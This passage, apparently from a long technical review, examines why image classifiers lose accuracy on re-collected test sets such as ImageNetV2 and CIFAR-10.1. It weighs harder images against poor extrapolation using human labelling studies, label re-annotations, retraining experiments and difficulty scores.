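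Testing models trained on other data is a better way to separate the two explanations. Because ImageNet has classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on that dataset. The networks' training should not have favoured the original test pictures over those of CIFAR-10.2. Their accuracies fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets but still below it. The researchers concluded that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 pictures, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. After further training on CIFAR-10, the networks moved to the same line as ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

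The corresponding test for ImageNetV2 needs classifiers trained on something other than ImageNet. In early 2021, Mania and Sra knew of only one, CLIP, that did clearly better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicts. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. Several other models with large training sets stayed close to the line, so more data was evidently not enough to rise above it.

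## Whether people also find the new images harder

If ImageNetV2 has a larger share of difficult images, people might do worse on it too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people classify images from both test sets. Each person's accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point between the two, while models tested on the same images were 5 to 8 points less accurate on ImageNetV2. The researchers conclude that "robustness to small distribution shifts is a real problem for neural networks". But the result is hard to interpret because these people were so accurate on the original images that somewhat harder ones might barely have lowered their scores.

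### Training people for 1,000 classes

All five labellers, known as A to E, were among the paper's six authors. Four of those six had also co-written the ImageNetV2 study, so at least three labellers came from the team that created the new test set.

People need training for this task, since ImageNet has 118 classes of dog and five of turtle. From October 2019, the labellers practised on 3,000 images from the original test set that were not part of the later test, but not on any from ImageNetV2. They also practised on terriers, monkeys, insects and other confusing groups, with immediate feedback, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart. During the test they could consult this guide and 100 training images per class.

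The test consisted of 1,000 images from each set, balanced across classes and shuffled together. The labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and 36 hours on the whole task.

Scoring the answers required new labels because each ImageNet image has only one official label, even if it shows a desk, a screen and a coffee mug. Labellers A, B and C therefore marked 182,597 distinct answers as correct or incorrect. These were the top answers of 72 models on 40,683 images from the old and new sets. Multi-label accuracy counts an answer as right if it matches any of the correct labels. For example, an African elephant with tusks may also be called a "tusker", a separate ImageNet class. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), the recommended scoring also accepts answers that the reviewers marked as unclear and leaves out problematic images.

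Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images while making these labels, so they avoided the data for six months before training. D and E had never seen the images and did about as well, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

| Participant | Original test set (multi-label, %, 95% interval) | ImageNetV2 (multi-label, %, 95% interval) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 (81.8–86.4) | 75.7 (73.2–78.7) | 8.4 |
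| AdvProp | 93.6 (91.9–95.0) | 88.3 (86.5–90.6) | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 (94.0–96.7) | 89.6 (87.9–91.8) | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 (90.0–93.5) | 91.1 (89.6–93.2) | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 (93.1–96.0) | 93.9 (92.6–95.6) | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 (94.9–97.3) | 96.7 (95.9–98.1) | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 (94.3–96.9) | 94.8 (93.7–96.4) | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 (96.0–98.2) | 96.5 (95.6–97.9) | 0.7 |

FixRes, the best model in the study, was trained on a billion Instagram images before ImageNet. It was about as accurate as person D on the original images, but its accuracy fell 5.9 points on the new ones, while D's fell 0.9.

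### What the new scoring removes

Even the best models lose about 11 points on ImageNetV2 under the usual top-1 scoring. Multi-label scoring, which accepts any correct label for an image, reduces the loss to 5 to 8 points, removing about a quarter to a half of the drop.

This comparison is approximate, partly because it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 the 1,000 new images came from, as *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* points out. The labellers had annotated images from all three versions, two of which are much easier than MatchedFrequency. Most of the sample probably came from MatchedFrequency, because the top-1 drop in an equal mix of the three would average only about 4 points, whereas ResNet-50 lost 8.

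Much of the reduction also comes from the percentage scale. The median model scored 8.9 points higher with multi-label scoring than with top-1 scoring, and the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is close to 100%. With multi-label scoring, ResNet-50 fell by 0.31 on the probit scale, AdvProp by 0.33 and FixRes by 0.44, each with a margin of error of 0.13 to 0.17. With top-1 scoring, a shift of 0.35 fits the published accuracies, so multi-label scoring removes practically none of the drop on this scale. FixRes still had an error rate of 10.4% on the new images, compared with 4.5% on the original ones.

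### How much people could have lost

The scale matters for people too, since four of the five started at about 95% accuracy or higher. If the new images were harder for people by the same amount as for ResNet-50, each person's accuracy would fall by 0.31 on the probit scale. Person D's would fall from 1.72 to 1.41, or from 95.7% to 92.1%.

| Person | Predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted loss (points) | Observed loss (points, 95% interval) |
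|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.3 | 5.6 | 0.8 (−1.6 to 3.2) |
| B | 90.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 (−1.2 to 2.8) |
| C | 92.9 | 3.3 | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.1) |
| D | 92.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) |
| E | 94.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 (−0.8 to 2.2) |

The predicted loss averages 3.9 points, less than half of what ResNet-50 lost. So a good part of the contrast between people and this model would appear even if both found the new images equally hard. But people lost only 0.5 points on average, and all five predictions lie outside the observed intervals, so the ceiling can't explain the whole contrast. The comparison with FixRes supports this without relying on a curve, because FixRes started level with person D and lost far more.

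The table makes the evidence look more decisive than it is. The five people saw the same images, so a lucky draw of easy new images would have helped all of them. Given this, the average loss could be as high as about 2.4 points. ResNet-50's shift is also uncertain, and at the mild end of its range people should have lost only about 2 points.

The harder-examples explanation also doesn't have to account for the entire shift. Engstrom and colleagues estimate from re-measured worker agreement that it accounts for about 70% of the drop. If 70% of the shift applied to people as well, they would lose about 2.5 points based on ResNet-50's shift and about 4 based on FixRes's larger shift. The lower figure is just outside the range consistent with the data. The extra difficulty in ImageNetV2 therefore seems to affect careful people less than models, but it may well affect them somewhat.

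Shankar and colleagues emphasize the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the best labeller scored above 99% on both sets. These classes are the least informative about whether people find the new images harder, because people's accuracy was already so close to 100% that harder images would lower it only slightly. Person D went from 98.8% to 98.4%. The prediction based on ResNet-50's shift on objects is 97.3%, which is within the margin of error of Person D's result. Person E also started at 98.8% and fell to 97.0%, slightly more than predicted.

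People and models also had trouble with different images. All five labellers failed on the same ten of the 2,000 test images, nine of them of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models failed on the same 27, 19 of them of objects, including a nail and a spotlight. Only two images were in both groups. A test set could therefore gain many images that models fail on, like the nail, without becoming noticeably harder for people.

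### Images that took people longer

The labellers' speed gives a rough measure of each image's difficulty. Shankar and colleagues counted an image as fast if the median labeller needed at most 60 seconds, and found that 77% of the original images and 73% of the new ones were fast. The difference is only about as large as its margin of error, but it is weak evidence that people found the new images slightly harder, even though their accuracy barely changed.

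On fast images, ResNet-50 still lost 7.2 points of accuracy, AdvProp 3.6 and FixRes 3.9. These figures and the overall accuracies imply that FixRes fell by about 11 points on the slow images, from roughly 93% to 82%.

FixRes's 5.9-point accuracy drop can be split into a harder-examples part and an extrapolation part by using fast and slow as the two levels of difficulty. The share of slow images rose by 4 points, and the model was about 10 points less accurate on slow new images than on fast ones, so the harder-examples part is only 0.4 points. The other 5.5 points are in the extrapolation part.

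That is the strongest support for poor extrapolation in this experiment. But two levels are a very coarse measure, so the new images could be harder within each level. Labelling time also includes the time people spend finding the right class among 1,000 and comparing similar dog breeds, which may have little to do with what makes an image hard for a network.

### Why crowd workers and trained labellers differ

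In Engstrom and colleagues' data, agreement among crowd workers was 4.5 points lower on the new images than on the old. The trained labellers were almost as accurate on the new images as on the old. Both results can be right, because a worker may have several reasons not to select an image.

A crowd worker may not know the class. Workers get a definition and a link to Wikipedia, which is little help in telling a terrapin from a mud turtle, while the labellers had practised such distinctions for weeks. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels on classes this similar. But unfamiliar classes alone can't explain the difference between the test sets, since every class makes up the same share of both. To explain it, the new set would also need more pictures that require expert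 knowledge, such as atypical terrapins.

The label may also be doubtful. One original test image shows a wedding party in front of a picket fence and is officially labeled "picket fence". A worker might overlook the fence. A model that answers "gown" is wrong under top-1 scoring, but an expert who gives the same answer is right under multi-label scoring. If ImageNetV2 had more images like this, worker agreement and top-1 accuracy would fall while the experts' multi-label accuracy stayed the same. This fits the pattern well but can't be the whole explanation, because the models also lost 5 to 8 points under multi-label scoring, which counts "gown" as correct.

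Finally, the object may be hard to see. Someone paid a few cents to skim a grid of 48 pictures can miss a small or half-hidden object that a labeller finds after half a minute. A standard network can't take longer over a hard image, because it uses the same amount of computation on every image. On this explanation, the new images would be visually harder, and the experts would have compensated with extra effort. The small difference in labelling speed is weak evidence for this.

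Worker agreement probably reflects all of these. Some of the 8 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to harder examples may therefore come from images with doubtful labels, and the experts' steady accuracy does not contradict that estimate.

### The hardest images in CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues ran a smaller human test on CIFAR-10, whose ten everyday classes people can label without expert training. They ranked the images in each test set by how many models had classified them correctly and kept roughly the hardest 5%, which gave 500 original images and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students at Berkeley labelled these images in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

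Four students were more accurate on the original images and five on the new ones. On average, the students' accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new images. Individual differences ranged from 4 points higher on the original images to 5 points higher on the new ones.

With only 115 new images, each student's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 8 points. Averaging over nine students reduces the noise from individual mistakes, but not the noise from which images happened to be among the 115. The researchers could have missed a real difference of several points, and they call the study preliminary.

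A more basic limitation is that the study tested people only on the hardest 5% of images in each set. A typical network in the study fell from 93.0% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images to 84.9% on the new ones, so it got about 15% of the new images wrong. Most of those errors must lie outside the hardest 5%. A larger share of moderately hard images would also lower accuracy, but this test would not detect it.

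The students also averaged only about 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. The images that models misclassify are evidently difficult for people too, at least at CIFAR-10's low resolution. This result therefore gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that the new images are harder only for trained models.

### Wrong and missing labels

A competing explanation is that the labels cause the drops. If an image has a wrong label, or only one of several valid ones, a model can recognize what is in it and still be marked wrong.

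ImageNet's labels have problems. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the original test set and found that recent classifiers' gains were much smaller when measured with these labels than with the old ones. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the best models' remaining errors. Nearly half were valid answers, according to Anzaku et al.'s summary, but people could readily recognise about 40% as real mistakes.

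The most recent re-annotation, by Volkov and colleagues, covers all 50,000 original images. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around every object that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from several AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label.

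Poor labels can explain the accuracy drop only if the labels in ImageNetV2 are worse, or more often incomplete, than those in the original test set. Reported shares of multi-label images are 48% for ImageNetV2 and 16% for the original set, but these figures come from two different annotation projects. Anzaku et al., who labelled the new images, gave annotators 20 suggested labels per image, while annotators of the original images had eight. Longer lists presumably lead to more labels.

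Even for the original test set, the estimated share of multi-label images varies widely with the procedure. Volkov and colleagues list earlier estimates from 11.0% to 21.6%, while their own is 33.3%.

Shankar and colleagues labelled both sets themselves, and the share of multi-label images differed by only 4.4 points. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on original images with several labels than on those with one. At that rate, a 4.4-point increase in the share of multi-label images would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. Even the difference between 16% and 48% would account for only about 3 points.

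*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* concludes that networks do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set once the scoring accepts all valid labels. Its results don't fully support this, because some networks still score as much as 11 points lower on ImageNetV2. The researchers also compared images with equal numbers of labels, using a stricter score that requires a network to find every label, and accuracy was again lower on the new images in most cases.

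Wrong labels are harder to compare than missing ones. Volkov and colleagues looked only at images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected labels on 4.7% of such images in the original test set, and from the official labels on 11.2% of them in ImageNetV2. They attribute the excess to labelling errors and estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images have wrong labels.

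This estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both test sets, which is in dispute. If the new images are harder or unfamiliar, the models will share more real mistakes, and the method will count those as labelling errors. The comparison also uses corrected labels for the old images but uncorrected ones for the new, so an image with two valid labels can count as an error only in ImageNetV2. Even if the estimate is correct, 436 images are 4.4% of ImageNetV2, well below the 12% of labels that are wrong in the original set. Volkov and colleagues expect ImageNet's structural problems to occur at a similar rate in both sets.

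Their data do suggest that labels could matter in a subtler way. EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% with the original labels and 91.4% with the corrected ones, while general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained 5 to 6 points from the corrections. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the original label on at least a third of the images that the annotators had relabeled as a different class.

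ImageNet-trained classifiers thus seem to have learned some of the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes, though the annotators were not experts on animal species and will have made some mistakes of their own. If the makers of ImageNetV2 had slightly different habits, the classifiers would lose an advantage they have on the original test set. People who learned the classes from a written guide would lose much less. The two-part split would count this loss as poor extrapolation, although it has nothing to do with unfamiliar images. Nobody has measured the loss, but the shared search terms and instructions should have kept it small.

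### Difficulty as time

Response time can measure how hard an image is to see without depending so heavily on class names or official labels. *How hard can it be?* (2017) describes an early version in which crowd workers judged whether an object of a given class was present in each of 11,540 photographs. ImageNet's workers answered the same question, but here the researchers recorded how long each answer took. They expected the time to depend on factors such as clutter and the size and position of the objects. A slow correct answer would indicate difficulty that selection frequency misses, because a selected image counts the same whether the worker needed one second or ten.

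Mayo and colleagues limited the viewing time instead, so people could not compensate with extra effort as Shankar's labellers could. In the notes to their *Minimum required viewing time dataset* (2023), they report that the effect of distribution shift, a change in where the images come from, depends on how difficult the images are. In Shankar and colleagues' test, FixRes likewise lost far more accuracy on the images that took people longer. Mayo and colleagues also report that larger models in most families did no better on this problem, but that CLIP was highly robust.

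The human comparison is dated. The labellers worked in the winter of 2019–20, and most of the models they were compared with are from 2018 or earlier. Later re-annotations provide better labels but did not include a new test of people on both sets, and Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the original set.

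## Whether the new images differ in kind from the old ones

If a re-collected test set contains kinds of image missing from the training data, adding some of its images to that data should raise accuracy on the rest more than adding the same number of extra old images would. If the new set only has more hard images of familiar kinds, adding a few should help little, because the training data already contain plenty. A network should also be able to learn to tell new images from old ones if they differ in kind. Recht and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10, where training a network takes little compute.

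### Training on part of the new test set

Recht and colleagues randomly split the roughly 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 into two halves with the same mix of classes. They added one half to the 50,000 original training images, retrained VGG-16, a standard network, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% for two different splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The same network scores 93.6% on the original test set.

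The gain is no larger than the variation between training runs. Another copy of the network, trained only on the old images, scored 85.3% on CIFAR-10.1. Ordinary extra data might also have helped about as much. For example, if the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, 2% more data would lower a 15% error rate by about 0.15 points.

In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues took this as further evidence that there is no large shift between the two sets. The 2019 version adds the possibility that the network was unable to learn the new distribution. That is a real concern, because the enlarged training set has only one new picture for every fifty old ones. If 10% of the new pictures were of an unfamiliar kind, spread evenly over the ten classes, the network would have seen about ten of them per class, next to 5,000 old pictures.

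The test half also has only about 1,000 pictures, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about 2 points. A true gain of 1 or 2 points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a recovery of most of the missing 8.7 points would have been clear. The experiment is evidence against a single simple change that affects most of the new pictures, such as a different colour balance, because a network could probably adjust to that from 1,000 examples. It provides little evidence for or against a collection of many rare oddities.

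The researchers also tried tuning the network's training settings for the new images. The best combination raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%, and even this small gain is probably overstated, because they chose the settings by their results on the new test set.

### Telling old pictures from new

For the other test, the researchers trained four networks to predict which test set a picture came from. They used 1,600 pictures from each set for training and 400 from each for testing, with the classes balanced. Two networks started from random weights and two from weights already trained to classify CIFAR-10.

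| Network | Starting point | Accuracy (%, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Random | 50.1 (46.6–53.6) |
| ResNet-110 | Random | 50.3 (46.7–53.8) |
| ResNet-32 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | 52.9 (49.4–56.4) |
| ResNet-110 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | 53.1 (49.6–56.6) |

All four intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. This is only limited evidence that the pictures are of the same kind, because the drop in accuracy does not require the two sets to be much easier to tell apart. An ordinary ResNet-110 classifier is right on 93.5% of the original pictures and wrong on 14.8% of the new ones. Someone who knew the labels could guess "old" whenever the classifier is right and "new" whenever it is wrong. Although this rule uses the entire drop, it would identify the source of only 54% of pictures in a balanced sample.

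The same arithmetic shows how many unfamiliar pictures could go undetected. If classifiers got every unfamiliar picture wrong, about 9% of CIFAR-10.1 would have to be unfamiliar to produce a drop of 8.3 points. A network that spotted all of these and guessed "old" for everything else would also score about 54%, which is within the intervals of both pretrained networks. If classifiers got half of the unfamiliar pictures right, about 19% of the set would have to be unfamiliar, and a network that spotted them all would score nearly 60%. The results are evidence against this second case, unless 1,600 examples were too few to learn the difference.

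A larger share of hard pictures would also make the sets distinguishable. If classifiers are 50 points less accurate on hard pictures than on easy ones, the share of hard pictures would have to be about 17 points higher in the new set to explain the accuracy drop. A network that recognised difficulty perfectly could then tell the sets apart with 58% accuracy. None of the four networks came close, presumably because difficulty is hard to learn from a few thousand small pictures. The test is therefore not very sensitive to either explanation, and its near-chance results mainly rule out an obvious difference in appearance.

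### Dividing up the old data differently

In a third experiment, Recht and colleagues checked whether the original test set was unusually easy compared with the rest of CIFAR-10. They divided the training images into five batches of 10,000, trained networks on four of the batches plus the original test set, and tested them on the fifth.

| Network | Original test set (%) | Held-out training batches (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
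|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6 | 93.5–94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0–96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2–97.4 | 93.0 |

The networks did as well on the held-out batches as on the original test set, and the corresponding check on ImageNet gave the same result. So the drop appears only when other people select pictures at another time, not when researchers re-divide one collection. Both explanations fit this result, because a later selection could contain more hard pictures or pictures of a different kind.

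The original CIFAR-10 test set is closer to the training data in one way, because about 800 of its 10,000 pictures are near-copies of training pictures, with the same object in the same pose but perhaps a different zoom or colour scale. Classifiers get 99% to 100% of these right. Near-copies were removed more strictly from CIFAR-10.1, so it lacks this advantage.

The effect is small, however. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on the 8% of pictures that are near-copies, its accuracy $a$ on the others follows from

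$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00$$

This gives 92.4%, so the near-copies raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, while networks at this level dropped by 8 to 9 points. A shortage of ships explains even less of the drop. Ships appear in 8% of the new pictures and 10% of the old ones. Correcting this raised the accuracy of weaker models by about 0.3 points and left the best model's drop unchanged.

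### A re-collection with its own training set

Lu, Nott and colleagues addressed the shortage of new training pictures with *CIFAR 10.2*, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10 that has 10,000 training and 2,000 test pictures. They made it for the 2020 ICML workshop paper *Harder or Different? A Closer Look at Distribution Shift in Dataset Reproduction*. According to Miller and colleagues, the pictures again come from Tiny Images, but the annotators were different from those of CIFAR-10.1. They attribute the difference from CIFAR-10 to changes in how people filtered the pictures.

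With a training set of this size, researchers can train one network on old pictures and another on the same number of new ones, then test each on both test sets. The accuracies below are invented to illustrate the comparison and are not Lu and colleagues' results.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on old test set (%) | Accuracy on new test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 old | 80 | 70 |
| 10,000 new | 74 | 72 |

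If the new pictures were only harder, a network trained on old pictures and one trained on new pictures would lose the same number of points on the new test set. If the new pictures were only different, the network trained on them would gain as many points as the other lost. In this example, the network trained on new pictures loses 2 points, so the new pictures must be somewhat harder. The other network loses 10 points, so training on pictures from the same collection as the test set also helps.

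Let $G_{\text{old}}$ be the loss of the network trained on old pictures, here 10 points, and $G_{\text{new}}$ the loss of the other network, here 2 points. The loss of the first network can then be split as follows:

$$G_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\frac{G_{\text{old}} + G_{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{harder}} + \underbrace{\frac{G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{different}}$$

That gives 6 points for harder pictures and 4 for different ones. This split doesn't require anyone to rate how hard any picture is. It also works if one training set is better than the other overall, because it compares each network's two scores only with each other.

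The split assumes that both networks benefit equally from being tested on their own collection. Without that assumption, the data show only that the two benefits add up to 8 points. The part labelled "different" would also include any labelling habits shared by the training and test pictures of one collection. Also, a network trained on 10,000 pictures may not behave like one trained on 50,000.

The best available evidence of this type comes from Miller and colleagues, whose ImageNet-trained networks lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks did. This suggests that harder examples and poor extrapolation each cause part of the drop.

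CIFAR-10.2 may be harder because the makers of CIFAR-10 had already taken 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images and may have left behind the less clear ones. Recht and colleagues limited CIFAR-10.1 to about 2,000 pictures partly to avoid this problem, and had to go through all the available pictures for only one keyword, "alley cat". CIFAR-10.2 is six times as large, so its makers may have had to accept more doubtful pictures.

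*Deephys* (2023) introduces a method for examining the individual units of a network, and its results fit this explanation. Accuracy was about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but units that responded to dogs or planes in CIFAR-10 responded to nearly the same features in the new pictures. The paper found little new in CIFAR-10.2 and attributes the lower accuracy to many mislabelled and difficult pictures.

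This evidence is weaker than it appears. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has units only for features that were useful there. If the new images contained an unfamiliar cue, there might be no unit that responds to it, and the network's activity could look much the same as before. The difficult and mislabelled images were also found by inspection and not counted, so they can't be compared with the size of the drop.

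### Sorting pictures by how much networks disagree

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tested the harder-examples explanation on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10. CINIC-10 is a useful comparison because it includes pictures from a source known to be different, ImageNet instead of Tiny Images.

They measured difficulty with a "confusion score", which requires no labels. Several copies of a ResNet, trained from different random starting values, each assign a probability to every class. For picture $x$ after $t$ passes through the training data, let $p_t^j(x)$ be the average probability that the copies give to class $j$. The confusion score is the entropy of these averages, itself averaged over all $T$ passes:

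$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_{j} p_t^j(x)\,\log p_t^j(x)\Big)$$

The score is 0 if all copies give the same class all the probability throughout training, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two classes, and 2.30 if they give all ten classes equal probability. Averaging over all of training matters because the scores of difficult pictures fluctuate strongly from one pass to the next. Averaging also gives lower scores to pictures that networks learn to recognise early.

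| Test set | Mean confusion score | Mean accuracy after 100 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57 |

The accuracies are lower than usual because the researchers trained their models without data augmentation. All three new sets have higher mean scores than the original test set. Error rates on low-scoring images were close to those on the original set, and most of the extra mistakes came from high-scoring images.

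Şimşek and colleagues then tried to predict each model's accuracy on the new sets. They sorted the pictures into 40 levels of confusion and measured the model's accuracy at each level on the original test set alone. They averaged these accuracies, weighting each level by its share of the new set's pictures. In the notation of the two-part split, the prediction is $\sum_d p_2(d)\,a_1(d)$, the accuracy a model would have if only the mix of difficulty had changed. Any gap between the prediction and the observed accuracy belongs to the extrapolation part.

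Recht and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 paper has an earlier, simpler version of this idea. This version divides pictures into an easy group and a hard group, and assumes that every model's error rate on the hard group is the same multiple of its error rate on the easy group. A larger share of hard pictures would then multiply every model's error rate by the same factor. But error rates rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler networks and about 3 for some of the stronger ones, so two groups with a fixed ratio are not enough to explain the results. Şimşek and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each model's accuracy at each level.

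Their predictions for several hundred networks, from simple to fairly deep, worked best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10. One would expect roughly this order if CIFAR-10.1 mostly has a harder mix of pictures and CINIC-10 also has pictures of a different kind. Şimşek and colleagues give another possible reason, that CINIC-10 has the most wrong labels. A mislabelled picture can have a low confusion score because all copies may confidently agree on the correct class and still be marked wrong.

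Wrong labels might also explain a small mismatch in the table. CIFAR-10.2 has a slightly lower mean confusion score than CIFAR-10.1, but accuracy on it is 2 points lower. *Deephys* reports that CIFAR-10.2 has more mislabelled pictures. If so, that would lower accuracy without making the pictures more confusing. This is only a possibility, because mean scores leave out much of the distribution.

The predicted accuracies are too low when the researchers take the scores from the first few passes of training, and too high when they take them from late in training. Scores from the fifth pass predict accuracy best. Şimşek and colleagues suggest that at this point the networks stop learning general features and start memorising individual pictures.

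Even if the reason for it is sound, the choice of training pass largely determines how much of the drop is attributed to poor extrapolation. Difficulty scores from late passes leave part of the drop unexplained, while scores from very early passes explain more than all of it, which would imply that models did better on new images than on old ones of equal difficulty. Only the observed accuracies single out the fifth pass. The good fit there therefore shows that a change in the mix of easy and hard images could produce the drop, but it isn't an independent estimate of how much of the drop that change did produce.

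The confusion score also comes from networks trained on the same pictures as the models under test, so it is circular, like any difficulty measure that relies on models. Şimşek and colleagues intend it to depend on the training data. They speculate that when those data contain few pictures like a given test picture, networks "extrapolate in an uninformed way" and fall back on colour or texture. Such a test picture can get a high confusion score, in which case the method counts a failure to extrapolate as a harder example.

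Their examples are more informative than the averages about whether the new images differ in kind. Pictures with high scores include planes that show neither wings nor tail, objects in unusual colours, and grey-scale pictures. These occur in the original test set as well as the new ones, which supports the idea that the new sets contain more pictures of a familiar kind. Many mistakes on pictures with low scores come from cues that suggest a particular wrong class. Networks mistake planes with the sea in the background for ships, dogs with pointed ears for cats, and birds with open wings against a blue sky for planes. These pictures also occur in both old and new sets, but measuring any difference would require counting how often each kind occurs.

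### How far the CIFAR results apply to ImageNet

Recht and colleagues ran the retraining and old-versus-new tests only on CIFAR-10. Retraining would be even less informative on ImageNet, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. Training on half of them would add five images per class to the existing 1,200 or so, an increase of 0.4%.

Training a network to tell old images from new ones would be a more promising test. With 5,000 held-out images, half old and half new, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points instead of 3.5. Guessing "old" when ResNet-152 classifies an image correctly and "new" when it doesn't would be right 55.7% of the time, so the test could detect even a difference just large enough to produce the accuracy drop. But the network might also succeed by using differences that don't affect accuracy, such as newer cameras or different image compression. One would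 still have to show that classifiers make their extra mistakes on the images that look new.

There is reason to expect larger differences in kind on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10.1 images came from the same stock of pictures as the originals, and the people who chose them first looked through the existing images for each keyword. ImageNetV2 required new searches and the votes of many crowd workers. The failure to find a clear difference on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't rule one out on ImageNet.

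The best ImageNet model lost 11 points of accuracy on new data, while the best CIFAR-10 model lost only 3, partly because it started much closer to 100%. Recht and colleagues note that one might have expected ImageNet models to be more reliable on new data because their training images are more varied. ImageNet's training set has about 24 times as many images as CIFAR-10's, with roughly 100 times as many pixels in each.

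The estimate that harder examples explain about 70% of the ImageNet drop can't be checked in the same way on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for difficulty using worker votes, which ImageNetV2 has and CIFAR-10.2 lacks. CIFAR-10.2 does have enough training images for a crossed comparison, which isn't possible with ImageNetV2 because it has no training set.

Another approach is to describe the differences between the ImageNet sets in words. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* introduces VisDiff, which does this automatically. The paper's conjecture about photo-sharing apps is a concrete proposal for how the new images might differ in kind, although upload dates are very unlikely to explain the drop on CIFAR-10.1. A description that fits one set better than the other may also be unrelated to the drop. One could test whether it is related by comparing accuracy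 on new images that fit the description with accuracy on equally difficult new images that don't.

Shirali and Hardt built LAIONet, a counterpart to ImageNet, by searching captions, without anyone looking at the images to select them. Models trained on ImageNet are less accurate on LAIONet, and Shirali and Hardt trace this to the way the images were chosen. A caption conveys only part of what an image shows, so selecting by caption keeps atypical images that a person looking at them might have rejected, such as an object seen from an odd angle or in an unexpected place.

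LAIONet's images could well differ in kind from ImageNet's if ImageNet's workers rejected nearly all images of a certain sort. If they rejected only some of those images, LAIONet has more hard examples.

ImageNetV2 is a much milder case, because people also selected its images, following nearly the same instructions as for the original test set. Workers agreed less on the new images, which suggests that the second selection was somewhat less strict. That would have let in more atypical images, but probably few of a kind that the first selection had excluded entirely, since the original test set also has images with low agreement.

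## Which training methods help, and what that says about the cause

Researchers have proposed many methods for making image classifiers more robust, meaning that they lose less accuracy when test images differ from training images. Most bring little or no gain on ImageNetV2. Whether that counts against them depends on why accuracy drops there.

If accuracy drops on ImageNetV2 only because it has more hard images, a method that prepares networks for unfamiliar inputs can do little to help there, and its failure doesn't show that it would fail on drawings or photographs taken in fog. But if the drop comes from poor extrapolation, the same failure is strong evidence against the method, because ImageNetV2 is a very mild change compared with what a classifier may meet in use.

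One can also try to infer the cause of the drop from the methods that do help, but this is harder than it looks, partly because of how researchers measure robustness.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

Plain accuracy on ImageNetV2 is a poor measure of robustness. Models lie close to a line, so almost anything that raises accuracy on the original test set also raises it on the new one. The size of the drop is not much better, since it shrinks as models improve. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, therefore compares each model with what its original accuracy would lead one to expect. The difference is its effective robustness:

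$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\beta$ is the trend among standard models, meaning those trained on the usual ImageNet training images without special measures for robustness. The researchers fitted $\beta$ as a straight line after a logit transformation, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches accuracies near 0 and 100% much as the probit scale does. A standard model that scores 76% on the original test set scores about 64% on ImageNetV2, so another model that scores 76% on the original and 66% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 2 points.

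A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. If a method lowers accuracy on both test sets, but less on the new one than the trend predicts, $\rho$ rises although nobody would want to use the result. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

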